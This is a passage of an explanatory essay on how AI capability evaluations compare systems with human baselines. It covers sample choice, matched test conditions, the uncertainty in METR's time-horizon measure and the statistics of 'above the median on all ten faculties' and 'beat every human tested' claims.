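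Which group is right depends on the claim. A firm deciding whether to give a system an accountant's work needs to compare it with accountants, since beating the median adult at bookkeeping would mean little. For a claim about general intelligence, a sample of specialists would make the human baseline too high in their own subject and provide no baseline for other subjects.

Readers often cannot tell who the people in a human baseline were. Leelawat and Griffin note that True Detective, another set of puzzles, takes its human accuracy from solve rates on a puzzle website, without stating how many people attempted the puzzles or who they were. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited the reports behind 101 tests of models that interpret images. Only 49 gave a human baseline, and 47 of those included a numerical score. Only one stated a time limit, and only one gave the screen resolution, which could easily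 matter when a question depends on a small detail in an image.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, lists what a developer should publish about its human baseline: the number of people, their qualifications, how the developer recruited them, how well they did, what resources they had, and any differences between their test and the AI system's. A developer without one should explain why a comparison would not be appropriate or feasible.

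### Did both sides take the same test?

Burnell and colleagues ask that people and AI systems get the same instructions, examples, response format and tools. These conditions are hard to match. In CogBattery, for instance, only the models took the text versions of the tests.

Leelawat and Griffin came much closer by taking students and models through the same sequence of steps, but some differences remained. The students could take notes and look back at their earlier answers, whereas the models received a fresh prompt at each step with all the clues so far but none of their previous answers. The students had to remember as many as 4,000 words of evidence or search the slides for it, yet the models did relatively worse on longer cases.

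Time and effort are especially hard to match. A system works on every question until it finishes or reaches a limit, but people get tired, bored or discouraged. The students earned the London Living Wage for the hours they spent, so they had no reason to rush, and the best player on each case got double pay. Their median time per case was 59 minutes. Students who spent 75 minutes per case scored 0.60 points higher than those who spent 50, a difference almost as large as GPT-5's lead over the average student.

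If the extra time caused the higher scores, much of that lead might disappear with more patient players. Leelawat and Griffin acknowledge that more able players may have chosen to spend longer, and that the prize may have discouraged those who saw little chance of winning. If time and score were unrelated, a correlation this strong would still arise by chance about one time in eight with only five players, though Leelawat and Griffin call it statistically significant.

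An evaluator can test how much effort affects human scores by offering a random half of the participants a larger reward or more time. If the two halves score about the same, the human baseline is a reasonable estimate of what these people can do. If the half given the larger reward or extra time scores much higher, the original baseline reflected effort as well as ability, and the system's percentile was too high.

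### Measuring AI systems in human working time

METR's time horizon measures a task's difficulty by how long people take to complete it, rather than ranking a system among people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure and estimated that OpenAI's o3 succeeded half the time on tasks that take people about 110 minutes. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, on new and harder tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

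The calculation starts from the human time T for each task. For each system, METR fits the curve

log-odds of success = α − β log₂ T,

and the horizon is the T at which the log-odds are zero, so that log₂(horizon) = α/β. If every human time is too long by the same factor, the horizon is too long by exactly that factor.

The human times come from small samples. According to Nguyen and Fithian, typically about four people attempted each task in the earlier set of 228, and METR took the geometric mean of the successful times. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid measurement and used an expert's figure instead. An online reanalysis, *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, argues that treating such times as known makes the intervals for the horizons too narrow.

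*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that including the uncertainty in human times widened the intervals by only 14%, because errors on different tasks largely cancel out. But an error shared by all the tasks would remain. If the people METR timed differed in speed from the intended population by as much as two people typically differ from each other, every horizon would change by a factor of 2.3.

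Such shared errors are plausible in both directions. METR's average leaves out people who failed, and counting their attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. But METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the timed professionals, who average about five years of relevant experience, lack the background knowledge of someone already working on the project. Measured against that person's time, the horizons would be shorter. METR therefore suggests reading a two-hour task as two hours of work for a new hire or a freelance contractor.

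The doubling time is much less sensitive. It depends on the ratios between horizons, so multiplying every horizon by the same factor does not change it. It changed by less than 10% in all of ErnestScribbler's variations. It could still be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger professionals, which would make long tasks look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data.

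The choice of tasks adds more uncertainty than the measurement of how long people take to do them. METR (2026) said the resulting intervals on the earlier tasks were often a factor of two in both directions. If that also held for the newer tasks, a horizon of 27 hours would have an interval from about 14 to 54 hours. The intervals can be even wider when a system succeeds on nearly every task. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6's horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. There were few very long tasks, and the human times for many of those were guesses.

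A system with a horizon of 27 hours fails half of 27-hour tasks, whereas the human times come only from people who succeeded, so the horizon does not mean that the system is as good as a professional at those tasks. The 50% success rate is also an average, and the rate varies between individual tasks. GPT-5 has a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, never on another third, and sometimes on the rest.

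To compare a system with professionals directly, an evaluator would have to give both the same time limit and count each side's successes. Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually match or beat the skilled people they tested on coding and optimization tasks. Models did less well on tasks that require judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. A horizon measured on software tasks with checkable answers is therefore poor evidence of how well a system does other work.

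### Above the median on all ten faculties

In the DeepMind framework, a system that scores above the human median on all ten faculties "is likely to perform well in many real-world contexts", while a system below the median on even one has a significant weakness. Because this result depends on ten comparisons, random error in any one of them can make it wrong.

Suppose a system's true level is one standard error above the median on each of ten faculties. It will score above the median on any one of them 84% of the time. If the errors are independent, it will score above the median on all ten 0.841^10, or about 18%, of the time. The errors will probably not be independent, because the same people take all the tests. If that sample of people happens to be weak, the system looks better on every faculty. The last column below assumes that the errors correlate at 0.5.

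| True level on each faculty (standard errors above the median) | Chance of passing, independent errors | Chance of passing, correlated errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 9% |
| 1 | 18% | 46% |
| 2 | 79% | 87% |
| 3 | 99% | 99% |

With 100 people, and counting only the error from sampling them, one standard error above the median is the 55th percentile. A system at that level should pass but usually fails. The rule can also pass a system that should fail. A system that is far above the median on nine faculties and half a standard error below it on the tenth passes 31% of the time.

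To claim that a system is above the median on all ten faculties, an evaluator should require each score to exceed the median by at least 1.64 standard errors, the threshold for a one-sided test at the 5% level. No Bonferroni correction is needed, because a system at or below the median on any faculty would pass that faculty's test, and therefore all ten, at most 5% of the time. The requirement is still demanding. With 100 people and independent errors, a system would have to be at about the 70th percentile on every faculty to pass all ten tests 95% of the time. With 1,000 people, the 57th percentile would be enough.

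Most people would also fail the rule, a problem that larger samples cannot solve. If people's abilities on the ten faculties correlate at 0.5, only one person in 11 is above the median on all of them. Burnell and colleagues interpret a pass as matching the cognitive capabilities of at least half the sample, but it is a different half for each faculty. Failing the rule is therefore weak evidence that a system is less capable overall than a typical person, who also has some faculties below the median. The rule makes more sense as a way to find gaps, which matter because a system that many people use for many purposes will eventually need every faculty. The evaluator should then report how far below the median the weakest faculty is, with its interval, because a shortfall of two percentile points has very different consequences from one of 40.

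All of this also assumes measurement invariance, meaning that a given score reflects the same ability in a person as in an AI system.

### Beating the best person in the sample

Burnell and colleagues' highest standard is the 99th percentile on all ten faculties. A sample of 100 people can hardly establish that a system meets this standard on even one faculty, because a system at the true 97th percentile would beat at least 99 of the 100 about a fifth of the time. Burnell and colleagues mention a "somewhat stronger test", in which the system must equal or beat the best score in the sample on every faculty, but they point out that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify.

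Beating the best person tested is a weak criterion because it becomes harder with every person added. A system at the 80th percentile of human performance has a 33% chance of beating all of five randomly chosen people and a 1% chance of beating all of 20. Developers who want to claim that their system beat every human tested therefore have an incentive to test few humans.

The best score also depends on a single person's luck. In the DetectBench example, where everyone has a true accuracy of 74%, the chance that at least one of 100 people answers all 15 questions correctly is about two-thirds. A system with a true accuracy of 95% has a 54% chance of missing at least one question, so it could easily lose to that person despite being far better than anyone in the sample. The evaluator could remove most of this luck by giving the top scorers a second set of questions. The report should then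 state the sample size and the percentile the result supports, for example "beat all 100 people, so probably above the 97th percentile of this group".
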